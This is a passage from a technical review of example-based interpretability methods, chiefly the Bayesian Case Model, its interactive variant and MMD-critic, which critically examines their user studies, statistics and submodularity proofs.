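For the experiment with people, Kim and colleagues chose recipes because sorting them depends on understanding clusters but needs no special training. Twenty-four people, with an average age of 27, each matched each of 16 recipes to one of four to six clusters. They saw only the new dish's ingredients, not its name or instructions. For eight of the recipes, each cluster came with the ingredients of its BCM prototype, again without a name. For the other eight, it came with LDA's most probable ingredients. Kim and colleagues made each LDA list as long as the corresponding prototype's, so that neither format gave people more to read.

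Kim's thesis reproduces one screen from the experiment. The new dish's ingredients include cream cheese, sour cream, egg, sugar, vanilla, flour and peach. One of the four examples has cream cheese, sour cream, egg, crackers and pie filling, which makes it an easy match for anyone who has made a cheesecake. The others include a chili and something with vinegar, apple and raisins.

People gave 384 answers in total. They were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% of the time with LDA's lists. The average participant answered 6.9 of eight questions correctly with prototypes and 5.7 with the lists, and the total number of mistakes was 27 with prototypes and 55 with the lists. The average answer took 32 seconds. People spent 3% longer on prototypes, a difference well within chance. Their questionnaires showed no significant preference for either format, so asking only which one they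 liked would have missed the difference in accuracy. In their earlier technical report, Kim and colleagues remark that participants seemed to have no insight into their better performance with prototypes.

The gap is large, but the statistics are less rigorous than they look. Kim and colleagues report a chi-square of 12.15 with $N = 24$, which matches a test that treats all 384 answers as independent, with 165 of 192 correct in one condition and 137 of 192 in the other. The answers aren't independent, because each person gave 16 of them. Since everyone used both formats, a better test would have compared each person's two scores. A gap of 15 points would probably still be significant under that test. The choice of recipes is a bigger worry. Half the participants did the BCM block first and half did the LDA block first, which controls for practice and fatigue. But Kim and colleagues don't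 mention swapping recipes between the blocks, and if the eight LDA recipes were harder, that alone would have lowered the LDA score.

The technical report states that participants never saw the subspaces, yet the conference paper's abstract credits the benefit to the "prototype and subspace representation". The experiment tested only the prototypes, so its results don't show whether adding the subspaces would have helped. Marking beer, chili powder and tomato in the chili recipe might have helped people further by drawing attention away from salt and oil, or it might have misled them, since tomato is just as common in pasta dishes.

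The experiment also changed two things at once: the model that found the clusters and the format that described them. One reviewer, who suspected that participants had seen the names of the prototype recipes, suggested a fairer version of the LDA condition. It would show the recipe with the highest probability under each LDA topic, which is a common way to get a representative item from a topic. Kim and colleagues answered that they had hidden the names, but they didn't run the comparison. It would still be worth running. If people did as well with LDA's most probable recipe, or with a medoid, then the benefit would come from seeing a whole dish, and BCM's method for choosing it would add nothing. This seems quite likely for recipes, since almost any cheesecake recipe is recognisable as a cheesecake. (The wording on the screen differed as well. The prototypes appeared as an "example recipe"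 and the lists as "typical ingredients", and people may read the two differently.)

Two other features of the design look suspicious but probably did little to favour BCM:

- Kim and colleagues reran LDA from different starting points until they could recognise the true clusters in its output. This protected LDA from a bad run, so if anything it made the comparison harder for BCM. The cost is that the experiment can't show how often either model would give usable clusters to someone who doesn't already know what to look for.
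- Kim was one of the two people who coded the correct answers. The other was an independent analyst, and they agreed on every recipe. Both models also put every recipe in the cluster that the coders chose, which left little room for bias.

But that complete agreement suggests that few of the recipes were borderline, and people may need a different kind of help with a dish that falls between two clusters. Because the model was right every time, the experiment also can't show whether prototypes help people notice when a model is wrong.

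Participants also knew about cooking, so a prototype could work by reminding them of a category they already had, such as cheesecake, and they could fill in the rest themselves. An archivist looking at an unfamiliar kind of scientific image has no such category. There seems to be no published replication of the experiment, with recipes or with anything less familiar, so the direct evidence that BCM's prototypes help people sort data comes from these 24 participants.

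### Letting people change the clusters

When the same data support several groupings, the user may want a particular one. A shop might group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and grouping them by location might suit how it organises its sales staff. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) designed *iBCM*, the interactive version of the model, for this situation. Users can change which features count as important and choose a different item as a cluster's prototype.

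Suppose a cluster's prototype is a yellow triangle and the user marks colour as important. The program assigns the colour of every yellow item to that cluster and reassigns all the other feature values at random. Gibbs sampling then continues from these assignments, so it starts with the user's preference but can still move away from it if other assignments fit the data better. If the user was only somewhat confident and the sampler reaches a different conclusion about a feature, the program reports the disagreement and invites the user to repeat the instruction with high confidence, which overrides the data.

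Kim, Glassman and colleagues tried this with 24 people, using coloured and patterned shapes. They built eight datasets, each with two or three features and two to five clusters, so that several groupings were equally good by the model's score. Participants first said how they wanted to group the shapes. They then saw the grouping BCM had picked, rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they wanted, edited it until they were satisfied, and rated it again. Ratings rose significantly on all eight datasets.

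This result is unsurprising, because the ordinary BCM had no information about what the person wanted and picked one of several equally good answers, while the interactive version let the person correct it and rerun it up to 50 times (nobody used more than 31). The experiment shows that the controls work, but not that editing prototypes is better than other ways of editing clusters, such as dragging items between groups, because it didn't compare them. The researchers also recorded the intended grouping at the start, so they could have counted how many shapes ended up in the right place, but they report only the ratings.

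Even for the ratings, the reported statistics don't fit the design. Kim and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in paired ratings, and reported $z$ values of about 6.1 for each dataset. With 24 pairs, the largest possible value is about 4.9, and only if every person's rating rises by the same amount. The design table's caption also describes four groups of four, which makes 16 participants rather than 24. The improvement is probably real, given how easy it was to achieve, but the published numbers don't establish its size.

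A more realistic test involved teachers of introductory programming. Hundreds of students may solve the same exercise, and a teacher who wants to comment on all the approaches can't read every solution. The system first ran the students' Python code through OverCode, a program that gives the same name to variables that behave the same way. It then described each solution by the variables and keywords it contained. Each prototype was one student's solution, with red boxes around the important words.

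In a pilot with three teachers, one said that the prototypes gave her "a starting point, instead of endless stream". The pilot also showed that one misplaced solution in a cluster was enough to confuse people. Kim, Glassman and colleagues suggest presenting the tool as a means of discovery rather than tidy organisation, so that users expect clusters to have some odd members.

Kim's thesis reports a fuller study with twelve teachers and 554 student solutions. The teachers had ten minutes per exercise to write down every approach the students had taken. For some exercises they used the interactive model, and for the others they used ordinary BCM with a button that replaced the grouping with another prepared in advance. This was a stronger control than a fixed grouping because teachers could still replace a grouping they disliked.

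Twelve of the fifteen survey questions gave significant results. Teachers preferred the interactive version, were more satisfied with their performance, and felt that it helped them explore the full range of solutions. They also found it useful to be able to change the important features, which is the closest this work comes to evidence for subspaces. But they didn't report seeing significantly more types of solution with the interactive version ($p = 0.35$), and the difference in perceived productivity wasn't significant either ($p = 0.09$).

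Kim doesn't report how many approaches the teachers listed, though a count could have shown whether they actually found more. A count would matter because one teacher reported having "fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)" with the regrouping button. Another said the button forced them to read the code properly instead of skimming it, so a tool that makes exploring pleasant might also make it shallower.

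### Predicting from parts of past patients

BCM seems to have had little later use. The clearest example is work by Moghaddass and Rudin, who compared it with their own model, Bayesian Patchworks, on medical data. Rudin also helped create BCM. Bayesian Patchworks is supervised, meaning it learns from cases with known outcomes, and it has no clusters. It treats each new patient as a patchwork of features from past patients, which they call neighbours.

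The neighbours vote on the outcome as well as on the patient's features, and each vote adds to the probability of that neighbour's own diagnosis. Suppose a new patient has four neighbours, three with heart disease and one without. With Moghaddass and Rudin's settings, each vote counts as 1 and each diagnosis starts with 0.001, so the estimated probability of heart disease is 3.001/4.002, or about 75%.

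A second version weights each vote by the number of features on which the neighbour is relevant. If each of the three patients with heart disease is relevant on two features and the healthy one on nine, the probability of heart disease falls to 6.001/15.002, or 40%. This weighting makes sense if a neighbour who resembles the patient in many relevant ways is a better guide than one who shares only an age group and a blood-pressure range.

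Moghaddass and Rudin tested both versions on three small datasets. The first covers 274 heart patients, with 13 features each, and the second covers 162 breast cancer patients, half of whom had a recurrence. The third shows whether patients with diabetes returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It comes from ten years of records at 130 US hospitals, from which they used samples of 500 patients. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. To get predictions from BCM, they fed its mixture weights to a separate classifier, as in the digit test.

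| Method | Heart disease | Breast cancer recurrence | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Patchworks, weighted votes | 84% | 79% | 75% |
| BCM, best setting tried | 82% | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Nearest neighbours, best $k$ tried | 83% | 76% | 67% |
| Decision tree | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| Support vector machine on the raw features | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 83% | 78% | 83% |

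These results are better evidence of how well BCM predicts than the comparison with LDA is. On these datasets, BCM was roughly as accurate as logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. That is respectable for a model that forms its clusters without using the outcomes. Most of the differences between models on heart disease and breast cancer are too small to mean much. For instance, the accuracy of Bayesian Patchworks on heart disease ranged from 76% to 93% across the five test parts. The difference was larger on the hospital data, where random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, beat both case-based models by at least 6 points.

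The table shows BCM's best results, but its accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With four clusters and $\alpha = 1$, it got 82% of the heart patients right. With eight clusters and $\alpha = 0.01$, it got 63%. Kim and colleagues had found that BCM's accuracy on digits changed little across reasonable settings, but they varied only $q$, $\lambda$ and $c$. A user without labels could not use accuracy to check whether they had chosen the right number of clusters.

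Moghaddass and Rudin argue that Bayesian Patchworks and the other methods perform about equally well on their main datasets, so interpretability can decide between them. They think the output of Bayesian Patchworks may be easier to interpret than BCM's, because a doctor sees past patients chosen for the current patient instead of a few prototypes used for everyone. In their example of a heart patient, BCM, set to use a single prototype, gives one that matches the patient on only 5 of 13 features, while the top neighbour in Bayesian Patchworks matches on all 13. But a plain nearest-neighbour search would also have found a past patient with identical features, so the example doesn't show what the more elaborate model adds.

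They ran no study with doctors or anyone else to test whether the output helps. The number of neighbours could be a problem in such a study. In the main experiments, each of 80 past patients had a 50% prior chance of being a neighbour, so a patient would have about 40 neighbours on average. The illustrations show the top four, so a doctor who studied them would see about a tenth of the neighbours that contributed to the prediction.

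## Why are prototypes not enough, and how are criticisms chosen?

The Bayesian Case Model shows people only examples that are typical of some cluster. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that typical examples are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset, and that people also need criticisms to show what the prototypes miss. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses a set of prototypes and then a set of criticisms.

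### Over-generalising from typical cases

People tend to over-generalise, so an archivist who sees twelve street scenes and eight portraits may conclude that the disk holds nothing else. In their conference slides, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo write that over-generalisation is consistent with evolutionary theory, and that algorithms can help counter it by showing minorities as well as majorities. The evolutionary work supports a general tendency, but it doesn't test whether people over-generalise from prototypes.

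A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that prototypes can leave out rare items. If twenty prototypes have to match the data in proportion, each stands for 5% of the disk. Suppose one photograph in a thousand is an X-ray. Giving the X-rays even one prototype would overstate them fifty-fold, so a good set of twenty leaves them out, and even a very careful archivist couldn't learn about them from that set.

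### The prototypes as a model under criticism

In statistics, "model criticism" means checking where a fitted model misrepresents the data. Statisticians usually pick a statistic, such as the largest value, and compare it between the real data and data generated by the model. Choosing a revealing statistic takes expertise. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, automate the choice by searching a large family of statistics for the one that differs most between the two sets. The result is a "witness function" over the data space, whose peaks and troughs show where the model produces too much or too little data.

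They applied this to neural networks trained to generate handwritten digits. They showed the digits closest to the witness function's peaks and troughs instead of plotting the function itself. These digits revealed consistent mistakes, such as a 0 generated under the label 7. This is already close to explaining a mismatch with examples.

Kim and colleagues replace the fitted model with the prototypes. Twenty photographs are a very crude model of a million, but they do imply that the disk is 60% street scenes and 40% portraits. Criticisms are real photographs from the parts of the data where this description is most wrong. In ordinary model criticism, the statistician would then improve the model, but MMD-critic shows the criticisms next to the prototypes and the viewer makes the correction.

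### Maximum mean discrepancy

Both steps of MMD-critic need a measure of how far apart two sets of points are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average value of a function on one set with its average on the other, and uses the function for which the gap is largest:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[f(Y)]\Big)$$

If $P$ contains more X-rays than $Q$, a function that is high on X-rays and low elsewhere has a higher average on $P$. The search has to exclude very irregular functions, since a function that spikes at every point of one sample would separate any two samples. The kernel sets this limit by restricting $f$ to functions of norm at most 1 in its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

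Nobody has to carry out the search, because the best function has a formula. Up to a scaling factor, it is the witness function:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the $n$ data points and the $z_j$ are the $m$ prototypes. The first term is the average similarity of $x$ to the data, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. The prototypes under-represent the region around $x$ if the value is positive and over-represent it if the value is negative.

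Substituting this function into the definition and squaring gives a formula that uses only the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

The three terms are the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, plus the average similarity within the prototypes. Each average includes the similarity of a point to itself.

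### Scoring prototypes and criticisms

The first term of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ doesn't depend on the prototypes. Subtracting $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ from it leaves a score to maximise, where $S$ is the set of chosen prototypes:

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

Jitkrittum (2017) labels the first term "relevancy" and the second "redundancy" in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*. Relevancy is high when the prototypes resemble many data points. Redundancy is high when they resemble each other, so a second photograph of the same street adds a larger penalty than a photograph of a different street. The empty set scores 0 by convention.

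For a set of criticisms $C$, chosen from the points that aren't prototypes, the score is

$$\sum_{l\in C} |f(x_l)| \;+\; \log\det K_{C,C}$$

The first part adds up the absolute value of the witness function at each criticism. The second part favors criticisms that differ from one another. It is the natural logarithm of the determinant of $K_{C,C}$, the matrix of similarities among the criticisms. With a Gaussian kernel, the determinant is 1 when every pair of criticisms has similarity 0, and it is 0 when two criticisms are identical. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so its logarithm is 0 when $s = 0$, −0.29 when $s = 0.5$ and −1.66 when $s = 0.9$, and it falls without limit as $s$ approaches 1.

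The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a kernel, the number of prototypes and the number of criticisms.
2. Calculate the average similarity of every point to the whole dataset.
3. Starting from an empty set, add the point that gives the highest $J$. Repeat until there are enough prototypes.
4. Calculate the witness function at each remaining point.
5. Starting from another empty set, add the point that gives the highest criticism score. Repeat until there are enough criticisms.

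### Four points on a line

The similarity between the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 can be measured with $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2}$. Points at distance 1 then have a similarity of 0.37, the points 0 and 2 have a similarity of 0.02, and the point 10 has almost none with the others.

With one prototype, $J$ is half the sum of a point's similarities to all four points, minus 1. The point 1 has the largest sum, 1 + 0.37 + 0.37 = 1.74, so it becomes the first prototype, with a score of −0.13. The witness function at 10 is then 1/4 − 0 = 0.25, because 10 is a quarter of the data and the prototype doesn't represent it at all. At 0 and 2, it is 0.35 − 0.37 = −0.02. If the user asks for one prototype and one criticism, the criticism is 10.

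If the user asked for two prototypes, the second step compares the scores of 1 paired with each other point:

| Point | $J$ as the only prototype | $J$ when added to 1 | Witness with prototype 1 | Witness with prototypes 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.13 | (already chosen) | (prototype) | (prototype) |
| 2 | −0.31 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10 | −0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | (prototype) |

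Now 10 is the second prototype. The points 0 and 2 tie as the best criticism, because only half of the two prototypes' weight falls in a region that holds three quarters of the data. So the same point can be a criticism or a prototype depending on how many prototypes the user asked for. To an archivist, the label "criticism" on a photograph should mean only that these particular prototypes represent its region badly, not that the photograph is an error or an oddity.

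The kernel matters as much as the number of prototypes. If similarity falls off more slowly, with $k(x,y) = e^{-0.01(x-y)^2}$, the first prototype is 2, and the witness function is about −0.13 at both 0 and 1 but only 0.06 at 10. Because the score ignores the sign, the criticism is now 1, the prototype's nearest neighbour, whose score is higher than that of 0 only in the third decimal place. This is reasonable by the formula, since a single prototype at 2 puts all its weight there and over-represents the points around it. But 1 is so similar to the prototype that a person would learn very little from it about what the prototype leaves out.

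Keeping the sign would avoid this, and 10 would be the criticism under both kernels. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes criticisms this way, as the points with the largest values of the witness function. The problem is worst with few prototypes, because each has a large, equal share of the weight. ProtoDash, a later method from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), lets the weights differ. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists among the method's limitations its dependence on the similarity measure and the need to set the numbers of prototypes and criticisms by hand.

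### Does greedy search find good prototypes?

There are about $4 \times 10^{101}$ ways to choose twenty photographs from a million, so nobody can score them all. Greedy search adds the point that raises the score most at each step and never removes one, so it can miss the best set. In the example, greedy search chooses 1 and 10 as the first two prototypes, and adding 0 or 2 as the third gives a score of 0.27. The set of 0, 2 and 10 would score 0.29, but greedy search can't reach it because it can't drop 1.

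For some scores, the loss from using greedy search is limited. A score $F$ is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a new item $a$ to a set $A$ gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set $B$ that contains $A$.

$$F(A\cup\{a\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B\cup\{a\}) - F(B)$$

A submodular score has diminishing returns, just as the tenth beach picture adds less variety to a photo album than the first. Suppose $F$ is submodular, is monotone (adding an item never lowers it) and gives the empty set 0. Greedy search for $m$ items then reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size. At each step, adding all $m$ items of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best one. By diminishing returns, at least one of those items must close at least $1/m$ of the gap by itself, and greedy search picks an item at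 least that good. After $m$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$. In slides on the paper, Gao (2017) notes that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than this for submodular scores in general, unless P = NP.

Kim and colleagues prove that $J$ is monotone and submodular under certain conditions on the kernel. Szabó (2017), in slides that work through the proof, lists four. Similarities can't be negative, and every point must have the same similarity $k_*$ to itself. Each point's similarities to all the others must add up to less than $k_*$. Finally, the similarity of any two different points must satisfy

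$$k(x_i, x_j) \;\le\; \frac{k_*}{n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3}$$

The last condition is extremely strict. With four points, the limit is $k_*/85$, or 0.012 here, and the example has similarities of 0.37, well above it. With a thousand points, the limit is about a billionth of $k_*$. Under the example's first kernel, every two points would then have to be at least 4.6 apart, although similarity drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1. Two copies of the same photograph would break the condition under any Gaussian kernel.

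A kernel that meets the limit makes the choice of prototypes nearly irrelevant. If the similarity between any two different points were 0, and each point's similarity to itself were 1, then $J$ would be $2/n - 1/m$ for every set of $m$ prototypes. Small similarities change this only slightly. For a thousand points whose similarities are within the limit, the scores of the best and worst first prototype differ by at most two billionths. So the theorem guarantees a good set only when all sets of the same size are about equally good.

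The theorem also fails at the first step, even when all four conditions hold. In the example, the best single prototype scores −0.13, so adding it to the empty set, which scores 0, lowers the score. The same happens for any dataset of more than two points when the kernel meets the limit, because the formula $2/n - 1/m$ then gives a first prototype a score of about $2/n - 1$, which is negative. This drop breaks monotonicity, and the second prototype's larger gain of about 1/2 breaks diminishing returns.

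The proof doesn't cover that step. As Szabó presents it, the argument divides by a quantity that it assumes to be positive, and for the empty set that quantity is 0. Once there is one prototype, the problem goes away. The standard argument then gives a weaker guarantee, that greedy search gets at least 63% of the improvement available to sets containing that first prototype. (Szabó also puts three question marks next to another step, which treats larger similarities as always raising $J$. Similarities between two prototypes usually lower it. The conclusion seems to survive for non-empty sets, because such tiny similarities can't outweigh the gains from adding a prototype.)

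A program that stopped as soon as no addition raised $J$ would return no prototypes for the four points, because even the best first addition lowers $J$. The algorithm avoids this by adding the best available point until it has the number requested.

Descriptions of the method often leave out the limit on similarity. Kim and colleagues' slides mention only the condition on each point's total similarity. The documentation for Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a current implementation, states that the Gaussian kernel meets the requirement. This is true only if the user makes the kernel narrow enough for the dataset, and such a kernel would be useless for choosing prototypes. Kim and colleagues list weaker conditions as future work in their paper.

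The 63% guarantee is doubtful for criticisms too, because it requires a score that never falls when a criticism is added. Their score is submodular, but the log-determinant is never positive with a Gaussian kernel, so adding a criticism can lower the total.

Greedy search can still work well. In the example, it finds a best pair and, for three points, gets 93% of the best possible score.

*Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Pronzato, 2021) gives a better theoretical reason for confidence, because it bounds the error of greedy methods without using submodularity. Under fairly mild conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of chosen points $m$ grows, and numerical examples suggest that the bounds overstate the error. The result may not transfer exactly, since MMD-critic never chooses the same point twice. But it doesn't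 require the points to be almost completely dissimilar, so its assumptions are much closer to how people would use the method.

### Handwritten digits and dogs

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic's prototypes on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits, by giving each test image the label of its nearest prototype and counting the errors. MMD-critic did about as well as, or better than, k-medoids and an earlier prototype-selection method by Bien and Tibshirani. Its advantage was clearest with relatively few prototypes. Those results are the most useful because the chart goes up to 4,000 prototypes, which is more than a person would look at to understand a dataset.

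The experiments used two kernels. The "global" one was a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The "local" one also used the labels, setting the similarity of two images to 0 if they showed different digits. One conference reviewer asked whether this required knowing the labels of the test images. Classifying test images with the local kernel would have required their labels, and would trivially have gotten everything right. A footnote in the published paper explains that the local kernel was used to choose the prototypes, but the global kernel was used to classify the test images. The global kernel was slightly more accurate overall, so the labels didn't help.

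Like the digit test for the Bayesian Case Model, this test measures prediction. It is a better test of the prototypes, because the classification depends on them and badly chosen ones would cause errors. It provides no evidence about the criticisms, which it doesn't use. The paper's evidence for those consists of pictures and a small pilot study with people.

The digit prototypes show common ways of writing each number, and Kim and colleagues describe the criticisms as clearly capturing outliers. The dog pictures, from a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, are more informative. A neural network had turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers. For two breeds, the prototypes look like ordinary portraits of the breed. The criticisms for one breed include a black-and-white photograph and dogs in motion, and those for the other include dogs in costumes, which Kim and colleagues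 call "unusual, but potentially frequent".

Someone preparing the data might want to know about things like these. If a classifier will be trained on the photographs, it matters that some of the dogs are wearing hats. But the black-and-white photograph stands out more for its photographic style than for the spaniel in it, and the viewer has to work out which property made it a criticism. A different network might also have produced different criticisms. Jitkrittum suggests measuring how much the results depend on the network that supplied the features.

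The witness function is also harder to interpret when the data have many features. It is the difference between two density estimates, one for the data and one for the prototypes, and Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that such estimates can be very poor in high dimensions. For digits, they first reduced each image to two numbers, whereas Kim and colleagues used 2,048 for each dog image. The scores are still meaningful as average similarities, but it is harder to read them as showing which regions are crowded or empty.

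### Are criticisms just outliers?

In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the second half of MMD-critic looks like an outlier-selection algorithm. Outlier detection is an old field with many methods, such as flagging the points farthest from their nearest neighbours. The paper compared MMD-critic only with methods for choosing prototypes, and the reviewer called these baselines "straw-men".

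On a larger dataset, criticisms can differ from outliers, though the objection seems right in the four-point example, where any outlier detector would pick 10. Suppose the archivist's million photographs include a thousand similar X-rays and one picture unlike anything else, and no prototype resembles either. If similarity is 1 within each kind and 0 between kinds, the witness function is 0.001 at each X-ray and 0.000001 at the unique picture, because an isolated point is similar only to itself. MMD-critic would therefore rank any X-ray far above the unique picture. A detector based on nearest neighbours would flag the unique picture and ignore the X-rays, since each X-ray has 999 close neighbours. Finding the X-rays is more useful to someone who wants to know what is on the disk.

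Lloyd and Ghahramani found the same insensitivity to isolated points in real data. They used 66 measurements that the astronomer Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light, two of which are extreme outliers. They fitted a normal distribution to the other 64 and compared it with all 66. The MMD test showed no significant difference ($p$ of about 0.5), although the distribution fits the two outliers very badly. They regard this not as a failure but as a property of the kernel they used, which is sensitive to "dense" discrepancies.

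Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, makes the distinction explicit for particle physics, where a new particle may show up as a slight excess of events that each look ordinary. The paper shows that the witness function measures how much a point contributes, on average, to the overall discrepancy between a sample and a known reference. An ordinary-looking event may therefore contribute more than an extreme one if the sample contains more events like it than expected from the reference.

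The criticisms that MMD-critic selects may still be mostly outliers, even though the witness function isn't an outlier score. If the prototypes cover every sizeable group well, only isolated points remain. The diversity term also favours them. Choosing two criticisms with a similarity of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.09, which can easily exceed the witness value of either, while an isolated point incurs no penalty. The formula has no weight to balance its two parts, so isolation could dominate the choice after the first criticism. Jitkrittum asks what would happen without the diversity term, which would be easy to check.

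A fair comparison would keep the prototypes the same and choose the extra examples with MMD-critic, with a standard outlier detector and at random. Another reviewer suggested the random version, noting that people in the pilot might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Kim and colleagues' slides list outlier detection as related work and human experiments comparing it with their method as future work. The paper makes a reasonable case for showing people what the prototypes miss, but provides no evidence that the witness function is better than simpler methods at finding it.

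## Do criticisms and contrasting examples help people?

The only direct evidence that criticisms help people seems to be a small pilot study in the MMD-critic paper. Kim and colleagues count a method as interpretable if a person can predict its results correctly and quickly, so they gave people a sorting task. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph drawn at random from one of the groups. Participants had to identify the group it came from. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

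Participants saw the groups in four formats:

| What represented the groups | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images, 100 for each kind of animal | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

The first three formats contained the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. This is a good design choice because any gain in accuracy can't come from seeing more images.

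The experiment was too small to compare the formats reliably. The paper lists four participants, all men, while Kim and colleagues' slides list three. Each person answered 18 questions after three practice ones. Everyone used all four formats, so with four participants each format received about 18 answers in total, and a gap of 12.5 percentage points is about two answers. If people got 16 of 18 right in one format and 13 or 14 in the other, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) gives a $p$ value of at least 0.4. Even the much larger gap between prototypes with criticisms and random images gives about 0.06. An experiment would need roughly 150 independent answers in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 87.5%.

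The standard deviations make the gap look even weaker. Kim and colleagues don't say what they calculated them over, but it was probably participants, because single right-or-wrong answers that average 87.5% would have a standard deviation of about 33 points, not 20. If so, one participant scored very low with prototypes alone. For four scores to average 75% with a standard deviation of 41 points, the lowest must be about 15% or lower, and the other three must average at least 95%. (With three participants, the lowest must be about 28% or lower, and the other two must average at least 98%.) So one person's bad run of four or five questions could account for the whole gap, and the other participants averaged higher with prototypes alone than the overall average for prototypes with criticisms.

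People also took about 20 seconds longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone. This may be noise too, or unusual pictures may take longer to interpret. One participant commented that the criticisms "made it easier to locate the defining features of the cluster". If that is right, a picture of a dog in a costume could also help people with ordinary dogs, by showing which features stay the same.

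One of the conference reviewers suggested using randomly chosen criticisms as a control. Without that control, even a large and reliable gain would not show that MMD-critic's way of choosing criticisms contributed to it, because random images would also show some of the variation within a group.

Kim and colleagues called the result preliminary and planned a larger study, but wrote less cautiously in their abstract that the pilot "shows" that the method selects useful prototypes and criticisms. There seems to be no larger published test that isolates the effect of criticisms. Researchers still cite the pilot to support the value of criticisms, as in *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper about choosing which data points people should label. In *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), Karolczak and Stefanowski argue for using prototypes to explain decisions about tabular data. They rely mainly on theories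 of how people categorise things, and list evaluation among the open challenges.

### Learning a category

Other experiments have tested related kinds of examples, but they measure different things. Some test whether people learn a category, and others whether people learn what a model does or notice when it is wrong. Several measure only whether people like an explanation or find it convincing.

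For learning a category, the exemplar account in psychology predicts when an unusual example should help. In Medin and Schaffer's small set of cards, removing 0001, the unusual member of category A, would lower the chance of classifying the new card 0101 as an A from 61% to 30%. For the typical card 1111, it would make almost no difference, with 88% before and 87% after. So an unusual example mostly changes judgments about things that resemble it. (This can also do harm, since it would mislead people if 0101 really belonged to B.)

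If people work like this, the pilot wasn't a very sensitive test of criticisms. Kim and colleagues drew the test photographs at random, so most were presumably fairly typical, and averaging accuracy over all of them would dilute a benefit limited to the unusual ones. A better experiment would report accuracy on typical and unusual photographs separately.

Examples can also teach by contrast with another category. Psychologists have often studied this by changing only the order of the examples. In blocked study, a learner sees all of one painter's works before moving on to the next painter, while in interleaved study the painters alternate. According to *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, interleaving is often better, including for learning artists' styles. The usual explanation is that seeing different categories one after another draws attention to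 the features that distinguish them.

Boredom from seeing the same painter repeatedly is another possible explanation, but the eye-tracking experiments in *What Is the Mechanism Underlying the Interleaving Effect in Category Induction* suggest it isn't the main cause. When learners set their own pace in one experiment, their attention declined during blocked study but not during interleaved study. However, the size of the decline wasn't significantly related to how well they later classified paintings.

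But contrast doesn't always help. *What you learn is more than what you see*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which Carvalho and Goldstone changed only the type of category. Interleaving worked better when all the items were similar, both within and between categories, but blocking worked better when they were all dissimilar, probably because learners then needed to find what the members of one category had in common.

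This suggests that the best examples depend on what makes the groups hard to learn. Red foxes and kit foxes are hard to tell apart, so it would help to put similar-looking members of each group side by side. If a group contains dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and black-and-white portraits, people may need to see several of its members together to find what they share. MMD-critic's criticisms show variety within the data, but the method has no step for finding informative contrasts between groups. This is an extrapolation, though, because the psychologists changed the order of study, whereas the pilot showed people all six groups in every format, so some contrast was always available.

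### Learning what a model does

People can also use contrasting examples to learn about a model. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict how parts of an image-recognition network, called feature maps, respond to photographs. Each feature map responds strongly to some patterns and weakly to others. People saw reference images for one feature map and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

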